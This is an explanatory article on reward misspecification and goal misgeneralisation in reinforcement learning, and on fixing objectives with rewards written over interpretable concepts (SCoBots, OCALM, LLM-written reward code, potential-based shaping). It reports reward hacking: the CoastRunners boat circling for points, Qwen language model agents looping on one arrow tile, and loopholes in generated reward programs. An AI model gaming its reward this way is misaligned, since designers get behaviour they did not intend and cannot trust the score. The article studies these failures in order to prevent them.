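# Correcting a reinforcement learning agent's objective with rewards written over interpretable concepts

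## Rewards, concepts and two ways an objective goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. People write the reward, and they often write it badly, so that the behaviour that collects the most reward is not the behaviour they wanted. One remedy is to write the reward, or a supplement to it, in terms that a person can read and dispute, such as the distance between a player and a ball, or whether an answer flatters the person who asked. This is called a concept reward.

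### States, actions and return

Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) lists the standard parts. The state is the situation at a given moment; for an agent that plays an Atari game, it is the last few frames on the screen. An action is one of the available moves, such as up or down in *Pong*. Each action leads to a new state and a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for assigning a probability to each action in every state.

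Training does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, fixes how much less: a reward that arrives after t steps counts γ^t times its face value. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the expected return of a policy π as

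V(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where R is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t and landing in s_{t+1}, and E averages over chance. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure.

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that a boat earns no reward on its first two moves, then crosses the finish line on its third, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the race. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the boat instead ignores the finish and collects one point on every move, the race never ends and the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The first three moves contribute only 2.71 of this, but the total is more than 8.1, so with these numbers the optimal policy is never to finish.

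### Reading a concept

A concept is a property or relation that a person can name and a system can compute as a number. The extractor is the component that turns raw input into concept values, and its design depends on the kind of input.

For games, the usual extractor starts with an object detector, which finds objects such as the ball and paddles in a frame and lists their category, position, size and colour. Fixed formulas then use that list to compute relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one of them. SCoBots, the Atari agent that Delfosse and colleagues built, works this way. Atari researchers can also skip the detector, which is possible in few other settings. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program can copy an object's position and colour from known cells of the game's memory.

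Text has no objects like paddles to detect, so researchers often read concepts from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They do this with a small classifier called a probe. To build one, they give the network examples with and without the concept, record the activations, and fit a simple formula that separates the two groups. A probe can only find what the network already represents. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) shows this limit in image networks. Linear probes on an ordinary bird classifier got 9.3% of the birds' attributes wrong, while networks trained on attribute labels got 3.1% to 3.4% wrong.

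A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples of the concept. It is a second network, which takes an activation vector h, rewrites it as a much longer vector z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from z. A common training objective is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|z_i|

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term charges for errors in rebuilding and the second for every feature that is active, so the network learns to describe each activation with a few features out of many. The hope is that each feature then has one meaning. Somebody still has to work out what that meaning is, typically by reading the texts that switch the feature on, and may get it wrong.

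An extractor can sit beside a model and merely report. It can also sit in the model's path, as a layer of named concepts through which all information must pass before the model decides. That is a concept bottleneck. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, explain it with skin lesions, where the two stages might run like this:

- photograph → streaks: yes; dots: no
- streaks: yes; dots: no → melanoma: likely

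The second stage has no access to the photograph, so if a doctor sees that the "streaks" are a smudge on the lens and changes the yes to a no, a diagnosis that depended on the streaks will change too.

A concept bottleneck can lose little or no accuracy compared with an ordinary network. In grading knee X-rays for arthritis, Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bottleneck had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441 on a four-level severity scale). In sorting birds into 200 species, it was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Labeling is the bigger drawback, since a task with m concepts takes m times as much annotation. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 and found 72 that used the same collection of bird photographs, which has noisy and missing annotations.

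An interpretable model can still rely on the wrong concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling may predict arthritis very well without causing it, and that a concept bottleneck model will still use the correlation. This may do no harm in diagnosis, but it can lead an agent to act wrongly when the correlation no longer holds.

### When the reward is wrong

A reward is misspecified when maximising it produces behaviour the designer did not want. The standard example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the race. The agent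 found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

The agent did very well at what it was trained to do, because circling let it collect single points endlessly. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as extra reward meant to help the boat along the course. On this account, the extra reward changed the optimal policy because it was not "potential-based" (a mathematical condition under which extra reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged). Clark and Amodei instead present the targets as the game's own scoring, but in both accounts circling earned more reward than racing.

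Language model agents have the same problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rebuilt a small boat race as a grid of text characters. The agent earns an observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden reward, which it never receives, measures real progress around the track. Before training, the Qwen2.5 models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, scored near the minimum. Reinforcement learning then taught them to step on and off a single arrow tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward settled at about 22 and the hidden reward near zero, though the 14-billion run ended before fully converging because of a limited budget.

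In this replication, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that ran proper laps without any training on the task, earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. The observed reward was therefore nearly the same for laps and loops, whereas in *CoastRunners* the loop clearly earned more. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to exploration, saying the trained models found the loop at once and never tried a lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. A misspecified reward can therefore lead to bad behaviour without scoring it much higher than good behaviour, if the bad behaviour is easier to find.

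### When the reward is right and the goal is not

*CoinRun* is a simple platform game that researchers built to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The character starts on the far left, a coin lies on the far right, and collecting the coin is the only source of reward (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The designers want the agent to collect the coin, so the reward is correctly specified.

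In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To check what the agents had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. "Move right" fits that behaviour better than "go to the wall", and much better than "get the coin".

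This failure is easy to miss in a score. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that shares the game's name, reports that an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A character that runs right will hit many coins by accident, and the paper suggests that the first agent's small advantage may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

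Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from a misspecified reward by whether the feedback was correct. The feedback was incorrect in the boat race. In *CoinRun* it was correct but underspecified, because "get the coin" and "run right" earned the same reward on every training level. Langosco and colleagues tell the two apart by checking how the bad behaviour scores on the training reward. The circling boat scores very well, which indicates a misspecified reward, while the agent that runs past the coin scores poorly, which indicates goal misgeneralisation.

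A misspecified reward has to be changed, because more training only makes the agent better at the wrong thing. In *CoinRun* the reward can stay the same, but the agent must see training levels in which the two goals require different behavior. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that a few levels in which the two goals conflict may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning the wrong one. They scale returns so that each level is worth between 0 and 1, and call the share of training levels in which the goals conflict α. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops at some policy within a small distance ε of the best, so if α is no larger than ε,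 it can stop at the wrong-goal policy. In their maze experiments, ordinary training kept misgeneralising in two environments until about 10% of levels separated the goals, while 1% was enough in a third. The 2% figure from *CoinRun* therefore can't be used as a general rule.

They also tried training that seeks out the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. This usually worked with far fewer telling levels, but in the most complex maze one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the shortfall poorly. The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in those rare levels. That is one reason to follow the order Shah and colleagues recommend, which is to make sure the scoring is good before addressing the variety of training.

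This limits what a concept reward can do. Extra reward for getting closer to the coin would not rule out the wrong goal in *CoinRun*, because on the original levels running right closes the distance just as well. The extra reward might still make the agent more likely to learn to seek the coin, since Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up goals that are simpler or rewarded more often. The same worry applies to *Pong*, where agents learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. *HackAtari*, by Delfosse and colleagues, presents this alongside *CoinRun* as a case of goal misgeneralisation.

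### Language models trained on preferences

For a language model, the prompt is the starting state, the model is the policy, and one can treat a whole answer as a single action. No game supplies a score, so developers build one. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. That score is a proxy reward, the reward actually used in training, standing in for what people want. A model that chases it too hard ends up writing text that the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the base policy, the model as it stood before this stage. For an answer y to a prompt x, training then maximises the average of

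r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ]

where β sets how much drift costs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. For the policy that maximises this expression, r equals β · log[π/π_base] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and the term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The log-ratio can therefore replace r in the preference formula, and developers fit the language model to the comparisons directly. The reward is still there, only implicit, and Çağatan and Zhao cite earlier work that found similar over-optimisation under DPO.

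When a reward is learned from human preferences, it can be hard to tell which of the two failures has occurred. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained in this way to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps it had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to be informative no matter what, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But the people who compared answers had been told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the reward itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labels on such questions were simply noisy. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. Goal misgeneralisation would call for more harmful questions in the training set, while a wrong reward would call for different instructions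 to the people who judge the answers.

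## How a reward is written over concepts

A designer can attach a reward weight only to a number that the system computes, so rewarding closeness to the ball requires a system that computes it. SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) compute such numbers in stages, and a person can read each stage's output.

### From the screen to a move

The first stage lists the objects on the screen. Besides category, position, size and colour, the version that Delfosse and colleagues tested records each object's position one step earlier and its orientation if it has one. Here is part of such a list for one moment in *Pong*, with invented numbers and with y counting pixels from the top of the screen:

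| Object | x | y | y one step earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| player's paddle | 140 | 100 | 100 |
| opponent's paddle | 16 | 126 | 122 |
| ball | 90 | 130 | 126 |

The second stage applies a fixed list of functions to these objects, which yields the relations:

- the distance between two objects, either in a straight line or along one axis
- an object's speed in pixels per step, and its velocity, which includes the direction
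- the point on one object's path that lies nearest to another object
- the midpoint between two objects
- the name of an object's colour

Another function keeps only the few objects closest to the player. In the example, the vertical distance from the player's paddle to the ball is 130 − 100 = 30, and the ball is moving down at 4 pixels per step. Users can add new functions or pass object properties such as height through unchanged.

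The third stage chooses a move. Delfosse and colleagues first train a small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, to pick actions from the relations. Such networks learn well but are hard to interpret, so an algorithm called VIPER builds a decision tree that imitates the network's choices. In *Skiing*, one branch of the tree picks "right" because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. A person can trace that choice to the distance, and then to the positions of the skier and the flag.

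The tree needs distances computed separately because each of its tests uses a single number, so it can't subtract one position from another. A network can compute distances from the positions. When Delfosse and colleagues removed relations such as distance, the network versions got noticeably worse in only one of nine games, while the trees got worse in six. A person also needs these relations to write a reward that uses them.

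### A weight for each relation

A concept reward multiplies each relation by a weight and adds up the results. If g is the value of a relation and α_g its weight, the formula is

R_exp = Σ α_g · g, summed over all relations g

and the agent receives this on top of the game's own reward.

Suppose a designer puts a weight of −0.01 on the vertical gap between the player's paddle and the ball, and 0 on everything else. The ball is about to move from y = 130 to y = 134, and the paddle can move 6 pixels in either direction or stay where it is.

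| Move | Paddle's new y | Gap to the ball | Concept reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | 106 | 28 | −0.28 |
| stay | 100 | 34 | −0.34 |
| up | 94 | 40 | −0.40 |

Nobody scores on this step, so the game's own reward is 0 whatever the agent does, and it stays 0 until somebody wins the point. The concept reward immediately makes "down" the best of the three actions.

With a weight of +0.01 the order would reverse, and the agent would earn the most reward by moving away from the ball. Delfosse and colleagues write that the extra reward in *Pong* should be inversely proportional to the distance, so that the paddle stays near the ball. But the formula they print is D(Player, Ball).y, the vertical distance, without the negative weight. An agent that maximised it would move the paddle away from the ball.

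A minus sign may not be enough to reward closeness either, because the distance can be negative. Delfosse and colleagues describe distances along an axis as directed. In the example, the distance is +30 because the ball is below the paddle, and it would be −30 if the ball were equally far above. No single weight on this distance rewards closeness, since a negative weight favours a paddle far below the ball and a positive weight favours one far above it. The table uses the absolute distance instead, which requires one more function in the list.

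The size of the weight is just as easy to get wrong. In *Pong*, a penalty of 0.01 per pixel of distance from the ball can far outweigh a point, which is worth 1, because the penalty applies at every step. Delfosse and colleagues report an average of 60 steps from the start of a point to its reward. An agent that stays 28 pixels from the ball for that long loses 60 × 0.28 = 16.8 before discounting. Anyone choosing a weight therefore has to know how often the agent will receive the reward.

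The weighted sum is also simpler than some of the rewards that Delfosse and colleagues later used. Their reward for *Skiing* includes the change in distance since the previous step, and the one for *Kangaroo* is a short conditional program that rewards the agent for moving left on some floors and right on the others. One could fit the *Kangaroo* reward into the formula by adding a weighted function called "progress along this floor", but then the function would contain most of the judgement, and a person who read only the weights would miss it.

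### Changing what the agent sees or what it earns

SCoBots also allow concept pruning, which removes a concept from what the agent can see without changing its reward. A user can remove an object, one of its properties, a function or a redundant action, or stop a function from applying to a particular pair of objects. Delfosse and colleagues pruned whatever they considered unimportant for each game they tested. They removed colour and straight-line distance in all nine games, and kept the point on an object's path only in *Tennis*. Colour would have mattered in *Ms. Pac-Man*, which was not among the nine, because it shows which ghosts are dangerous.

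Pruning is suited to cases where the agent relies on the wrong concept. In *Pong*, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are 99.6% correlated, and agents learn to watch the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the retrained agent could play even when the opponent was invisible.

Blocking a concept does not remove its information if the network can compute it from other concepts. One of the paper's examples blocks only the vertical distance between the two paddles, which is 126 − 100 = 26 in the invented moment above. But the distance from the player to the ball is 30 and the distance from the ball to the opponent is −4. These add up to 26, so a network that still receives both can recover the blocked distance. Removing the opponent as an object, as Delfosse and colleagues did in the trial, prevents this.

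A concept reward still lets the agent use any input, including the position of the opponent's paddle. In the same example, an agent that lined up with the opponent's paddle would be 4 pixels from the ball and would lose only 0.04 per step compared with one that lined up with the ball, so it has little incentive to stop relying on the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents trained with the extra reward did not rely on the opponent, so a weak incentive may sometimes be enough, but the design does not guarantee it.

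When the reward itself is wrong, the designer has to change it. In *Kangaroo*, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Hiding the monkeys from the agent would not change the points it gets for a punch, and would leave it unable to see the enemies it has to avoid. Rewarding progress towards the baby got the agent to complete the level.

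Neither method would reliably fix the *CoinRun* agent. It could still learn to run to the right if rewarded for approaching the coin, and there is no misleading object to prune.

Pruning can also remove useful information, since a misleading concept can still be a useful one. A *Pong* player who sees the opponent can aim away from it. Delfosse and colleagues found that a player can win without seeing the opponent, by returning steep shots that the opponent struggles to catch, but losing a useful concept may do more harm in other games. But having fewer concepts reduces computation. Training on *Kangaroo* took about 21 hours with the full set and 6 hours with guidance, which included pruning.

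Pruning only works if the agent's decisions pass through the concepts, both during and after training. A concept reward uses the concepts only to compute the reward during training, so the agent can be an ordinary network that takes pixels as input.

### A language model as the author

In *OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), agents take four greyscale frames as input but learn from a reward computed over objects. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes this reward as a Python program, choosing both the concepts and their weights. The program replaces the game's reward entirely.

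The language model starts with a few sentences about the game and the Python definitions of its objects, without the ones that display the score. It then gets three requests in turn:

1. Write functions that help to understand what is happening in the game, such as whether two objects collide.
2. Write a reward function, which may use those functions.
3. Adjust the rewards so that they lie between −1 and 1.

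In *Freeway* the player steers a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. The language model wrote functions that check whether the chicken has touched a car, whether it has reached the top of the screen, and how much of the screen it has crossed. Its reward amounts to

1 · (at the top) + 0.1 · (share of the screen crossed) − 1 · (touching a car)

where the first and last brackets are 1 if true and 0 if false, and the program cuts off any total outside the range from −1 to 1. Apart from the cut-off, this is a weighted sum of concepts, as in SCoBots.

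Kaufmann and colleagues trained agents on such rewards in four games and evaluated them by the real score, which the agents had never received. They also tested rewards that the language model wrote from a single request, without first being prompted to think about relations. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Game | Trained on the real score | Trained on OCALM's reward | Single-request version | Random play |
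|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 33.8 | 32.35 | 0 | 0 |
| *Pong* | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 | −20.7 |
| *Seaquest* | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 |
| *Skiing* | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 |

The *Freeway* and *Pong* results are impressive for a reward that nobody tuned. Kaufmann and colleagues also call the *Seaquest* result competitive, but that overstates it, since it was only 59% of the comparison score. In *Skiing*, every trained agent did worse than random play, including the one trained on the real score, so that game is little help in judging who writes the better reward.

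The single-request version of OCALM skipped both the step about relations and, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, the rescaling, so either omission could have contributed to the gap between the two versions. They also write that the two versions performed equally well in *Pong*, but their table of results contradicts this.

### Faults that a reader can find

The zero in *Freeway* shows the advantage of writing a reward in code, which people can inspect for errors. Kaufmann and colleagues traced the zero to a bug in the single-request program, which fails to identify the player's chicken. The printed program also seems to use the right concept with the wrong sign, as the *Pong* formula does. It adds reward when the chicken's y coordinate increases and subtracts three times as much when it decreases. Since y is 0 at the top of the screen, this rewards the chicken for walking back down, although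 the line is commented as a reward for moving upwards.

In *Pong*, the full OCALM reward gives the agent 1 for winning a point and 0.1 whenever the ball touches either paddle, including the opponent's. Five exchanges in which each side hits the ball once are worth as much as a point, so an agent could increase its reward by prolonging the rally. Someone who notices this can delete the half line of code responsible, which would not be possible with a neural network reward model.

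The *Skiing* program checks whether the skier has passed between two flags, but it compares only horizontal positions. A skier who stands still further up the slope, in line with the next gate, therefore counts as passing through it on every step. The program gives a reward of 0.5 for each passage, so standing still could earn a very large total reward. That would fit the terrible score, but the agent trained on the real score also failed, so the code may not be the cause.

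Delfosse and colleagues had a similar problem with a human-written *Skiing* reward. Their first version used the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them, so they added a reward for speed. Both rewards depend on where the skier is, but the aim is to get through the gate and down the hill. Both are also readable, and a reader who trusts a name like "gate passage" could easily approve them.

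Reading a reward can also raise false alarms, because a reader can see a loophole but usually can't tell whether an agent will learn to exploit it. In the full *Freeway* reward, a chicken waiting 16 pixels from the top has crossed 90% of the screen and earns 0.09 on every step. Twelve steps of waiting earn 1.08, more than the 1 for arriving. An agent could exploit this by waiting, as the boat did by going in circles, but the trained agents crossed the road almost as often as those that learned from the real score.

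Weights are especially hard to judge by eye because their effect depends on how often events occur in play. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their method, since the language model may not have the event frequencies needed to balance one part of the reward against another. They suggest revising the reward after seeing how it performs, which their one-shot method does not do.

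### Checking by training

Much of the work since then has been about that kind of revision. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats a generated reward as a program to debug. Its experiments mostly used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which an agent might have to find a key, open a door and walk to a goal. The rewards that a language model wrote for these tasks had two recurring faults. Sometimes small bonuses added up until the agent could earn a high reward without finishing the task, and sometimes the program misread the environment's data.

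The method trains an agent on the new reward for 500 episodes, then compares its mean reward with its success rate. If the mean reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the method warns that the agent may be collecting bonuses instead of doing the task. If both numbers are below 0.1, the reward may be too weak to help. The language model then gets the warning along with its old code and writes a new version, up to three times.

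On DoorKey-8×8, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without any extra reward and 97.6% with a revised one. On KeyCorridor, revision raised success from 31.2% to 86.7%. But in LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without any extra reward. The language model's first attempts at a reward lowered this to 38.2%, and revision raised it only to 54.4%.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gains and found that listing the typical faults in the prompt recovered much of the improvement. They also compared rewards written with and without feedback from a trial run, giving both sides this list and a full description of the environment. None of six comparisons across three language models showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple testing. Writing four rewards with the same training budget was also competitive. A designer may therefore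 get a good part of the benefit from a better prompt and a few more attempts.

Success rates don't show whether an agent reached the goal in the wrong way. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that should walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. Eureka, an earlier system that generates rewards and improves them using only numerical feedback, produced a humanoid that threw the package but still had good metrics because the package reached the target.

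Their alternative splits the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and keeping contact with it, and writes a reward term for each. After training, a model that can interpret video scores the agent on each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. The system uses these explanations to revise the subtasks and the reward code. On four humanoid tasks, its agents followed the instructions better than Eureka's, with a similar success rate.

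The evidence for better instruction-following needs some care, because the search for a good reward used a measure very similar to the final test. GPT-5 judged videos during the search, and Lee and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 to judge from videos how well agents followed instructions. The two models could make the same mistakes. The success rates avoid this problem because they come from the simulator, but they were about equal for the two systems.

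Candidate rewards are also hard to compare early in training. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) copies a partly trained agent, trains each copy briefly on a different candidate reward and checks which copy does best. The rankings were unreliable while the agent was still weak, because it had not reached the situations in which the rewards differ. A reward that looks useless at first can therefore turn out to be the best one later.

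On a simulated robot-arm task, Wu and colleagues started with a reward for early progress and then switched to one closer to the real goal. Averaged over eight runs, peak success was 0.389, compared with 0.215 when the second reward was used throughout. But the comparison agents had less computation, and giving them an equal amount raised their peak to 0.339. The gap was wider at the end of training, when success was 0.163 with the switch and 0.019 for the comparison agents with equal computation. Wu and colleagues don't claim that one schedule suits every task, and on a second robot task every method failed, so the methods couldn't be ranked.

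All of these checks take a lot of computation because they involve training agents to find out whether a reward is any good. *RF-Agent* (2026), which searches through possible rewards more systematically, still needs repeated training runs. Most of the checks also need an independent measure of success. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) points out that such a measure may not exist, and that designing one can be as hard as designing the reward. In *Kangaroo*, for example, the obvious measure is the score, but the score was the objective that needed correcting.

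It takes less compute to look for exploitable errors in the reward program before training anything on it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends doing this by fuzzing for programs that grade language models' answers in mathematics, coding and similar tasks. Fuzzing feeds a program many varied inputs to find wrong answers that it accepts. The paper reports that realistic bugs create whole regions of such answers, which optimisation can exploit to earn high reward with little correct work.

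The same idea should work for game rewards, although the paper doesn't test it there. A designer could place a motionless skier in line with a distant gate, or move a chicken one step down the screen, and see what reward the program returns. Either test would take seconds and expose the corresponding fault in OCALM's code. A single frame would not reveal a bonus that is too large only because the agent can collect it hundreds of times, so the designer also has to add up the reward over a whole episode.

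## When extra reward guides and when it changes the objective

Designers add extra reward either to guide an agent or to correct its objective. Guidance is meant to help the agent find behaviour that the original reward already ranks best, while a correction is meant to change which behaviour ranks best. The same bonus can have either effect, depending on the original reward, so a designer who wants one may get the other.

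### A bonus that cancels out

There is a kind of extra reward that can only guide. To build it, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher where the agent's prospects are better. In a climbing game it might rise with each floor. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever function the designer picks for Φ. The technique goes by the name of potential-based shaping.

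The proof consists of adding up the extra reward along a path. On a path of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards are

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). A sum whose middle terms cancel like this is called a telescoping sum. For a path of N steps, the sum is γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

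The second term depends only on where the agent starts, which no policy can affect. The first term has to vanish. If the path never ends, it shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the path ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Every path then gets the same extra amount, −Φ(s₀), and so does the expected return of every policy. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, points out that a policy that falls slightly short of the best under the shaped reward therefore falls short by the same amount under the original.

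Potential-based shaping can change which final state the agent prefers if final states have nonzero potentials. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts in a state with a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent picks the state with no reward. If both final potentials are set to zero, the shaped rewards are 0 and 100, and the agent picks the state with a reward of 100.

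Grześ had earlier suggested withholding the shaping reward on the final step. That fails because the states just before the end could have the same unequal potentials. When training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps, the agent's final state also needs a potential of zero at that point, even if it keeps its usual potential in other episodes.

A designer can turn a concept reward into guidance by using the concept as a potential, Φ. In *Pong*, a penalty of 0.01 per pixel between the paddle and the ball lowers the agent's reward on every step according to where it is. If Φ is set to −0.01 times the gap instead, the extra reward on each step is γ times the new Φ minus the old Φ. When the game starts with a gap of 30 pixels and γ is 0.9, closing the gap to 28 gives 0.9 × (−0.28) + 0.30 = 0.048, and letting it grow to 40 gives −0.06. The agent still gets a hint about which way to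 move, but its discounted extra reward over the whole game is 0.30 whatever it does.

### Whether any other bonus is safe

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward may make a worse policy look best.

The converse says only that, without knowing something about the environment, nobody can guarantee that a bonus that is not potential-based will do no harm. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods that use such knowledge. One of them, Generalized Reward Matching, lets an agent collect exploration bonuses that are not potential-based, then subtracts all of them before the episode ends. It requires episodes that end, and it may subtract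 only bonuses that the agent has already received.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a test for whether an extra reward keeps the optimal policies the same for any original reward, assuming the designer knows how the environment works. An extra reward passes this test exactly when every policy is optimal under the extra reward alone. If the original reward is zero everywhere, all policies tie, so an extra reward that keeps the optimal policies the same must leave them tied. Conversely, if every policy earns the same extra amount, adding that amount can't change their order.

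### Why a harmless bonus cannot repair a wrong reward

This has an awkward consequence for anyone who hopes to fix a misspecified reward safely:

1. The reward needs repair because an unwanted policy is optimal under it and the wanted one is not.
2. Repairing it means changing which policies are optimal.
3. An extra reward that is guaranteed harmless leaves the optimal policies as they were.
4. Such a reward therefore can't make the repair, and a correction has to give up the guarantee.

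In a small example game, an agent on the ground floor can punch forever for 1 point per step, or climb three floors at one floor per step. The first two climbs earn nothing, and the third earns 8 points and ends the episode. The designer wants the agent to climb, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, punching is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and climbing is worth only 0.81 × 8 = 6.48.

Suppose the designer tries potential-based shaping, with potentials of 0 on the ground, 5 on the first floor and 10 on the second. The top floor ends the episode, so its potential is 0.

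| Step | Extra reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| ground to first floor | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| first to second floor | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 | 3.6 |
| second to top floor | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −8.1 |

The extra rewards in the last column add up to zero. Punching keeps the agent on the ground, where the extra reward is also zero, so the two returns are still 10 and 6.48. Other potentials would do no better; one above zero on the ground, for example, would lower both returns equally.

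A designer could give the top floor a potential of its own to avoid the seemingly perverse charge of 10 points for finishing, but this would change the objective, and the theorem would no longer cover it. Climbing would win once that potential passed 4.83, since 0.729 × 4.83 is about 3.52, the gap between the two returns. It would win because the potential adds a bonus for reaching the top, which is 0.9 × 4.83 = 4.35 at that threshold.

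The same argument is even simpler for a language model if we treat its whole answer as a single action. The first step is then also the last, so the potential-based term is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer. A flattery score differs from answer to answer, so subtracting it must be a correction to the objective.

### How large a correction has to be

Once the designer gives up the guarantee, the size of the bonus matters. Suppose the agent gets a bonus b for each floor it climbs and pays nothing for going down. Climbing to the top is then worth

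b + 0.9b + 0.81 × (b + 8) = 2.71b + 6.48

which exceeds 10 when b is above 3.52/2.71, or about 1.30.

The bonus also creates a third option. The agent can climb to the second floor, go back down to the first, climb again, and carry on like this for ever. It collects b on the first step, the second, the fourth, the sixth and so on, which is worth

b × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) = b × (1 + 0.9/0.19) ≈ 5.74b

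This overtakes climbing to the top when b is above 6.48/3.03, or about 2.14. The correction works only between those two values.

| Bonus b | Punching | Climbing to the top | Shuttling | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.19 | 5.74 | punching |
| 1.5 | 10 | 10.55 | 8.61 | climbing |
| 2 | 10 | 11.90 | 11.47 | climbing |
| 3 | 10 | 14.61 | 17.21 | shuttling |

The first row also shows that extra reward that is not potential-based does not always change which behavior is optimal. The bonus of 1 is not potential-based, but punching still ranks first, so the bonus does not help a designer who wanted another behavior to rank first.

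There may be no bonus that makes climbing the best option. If the top floor were worth 6 points instead of 8, climbing would yield more reward than punching only if b were above 1.90, and more than shuttling only if b were below 1.61. A designer who raised the bonus until the agent stopped punching would get an agent that shuttles up and down the stairs.

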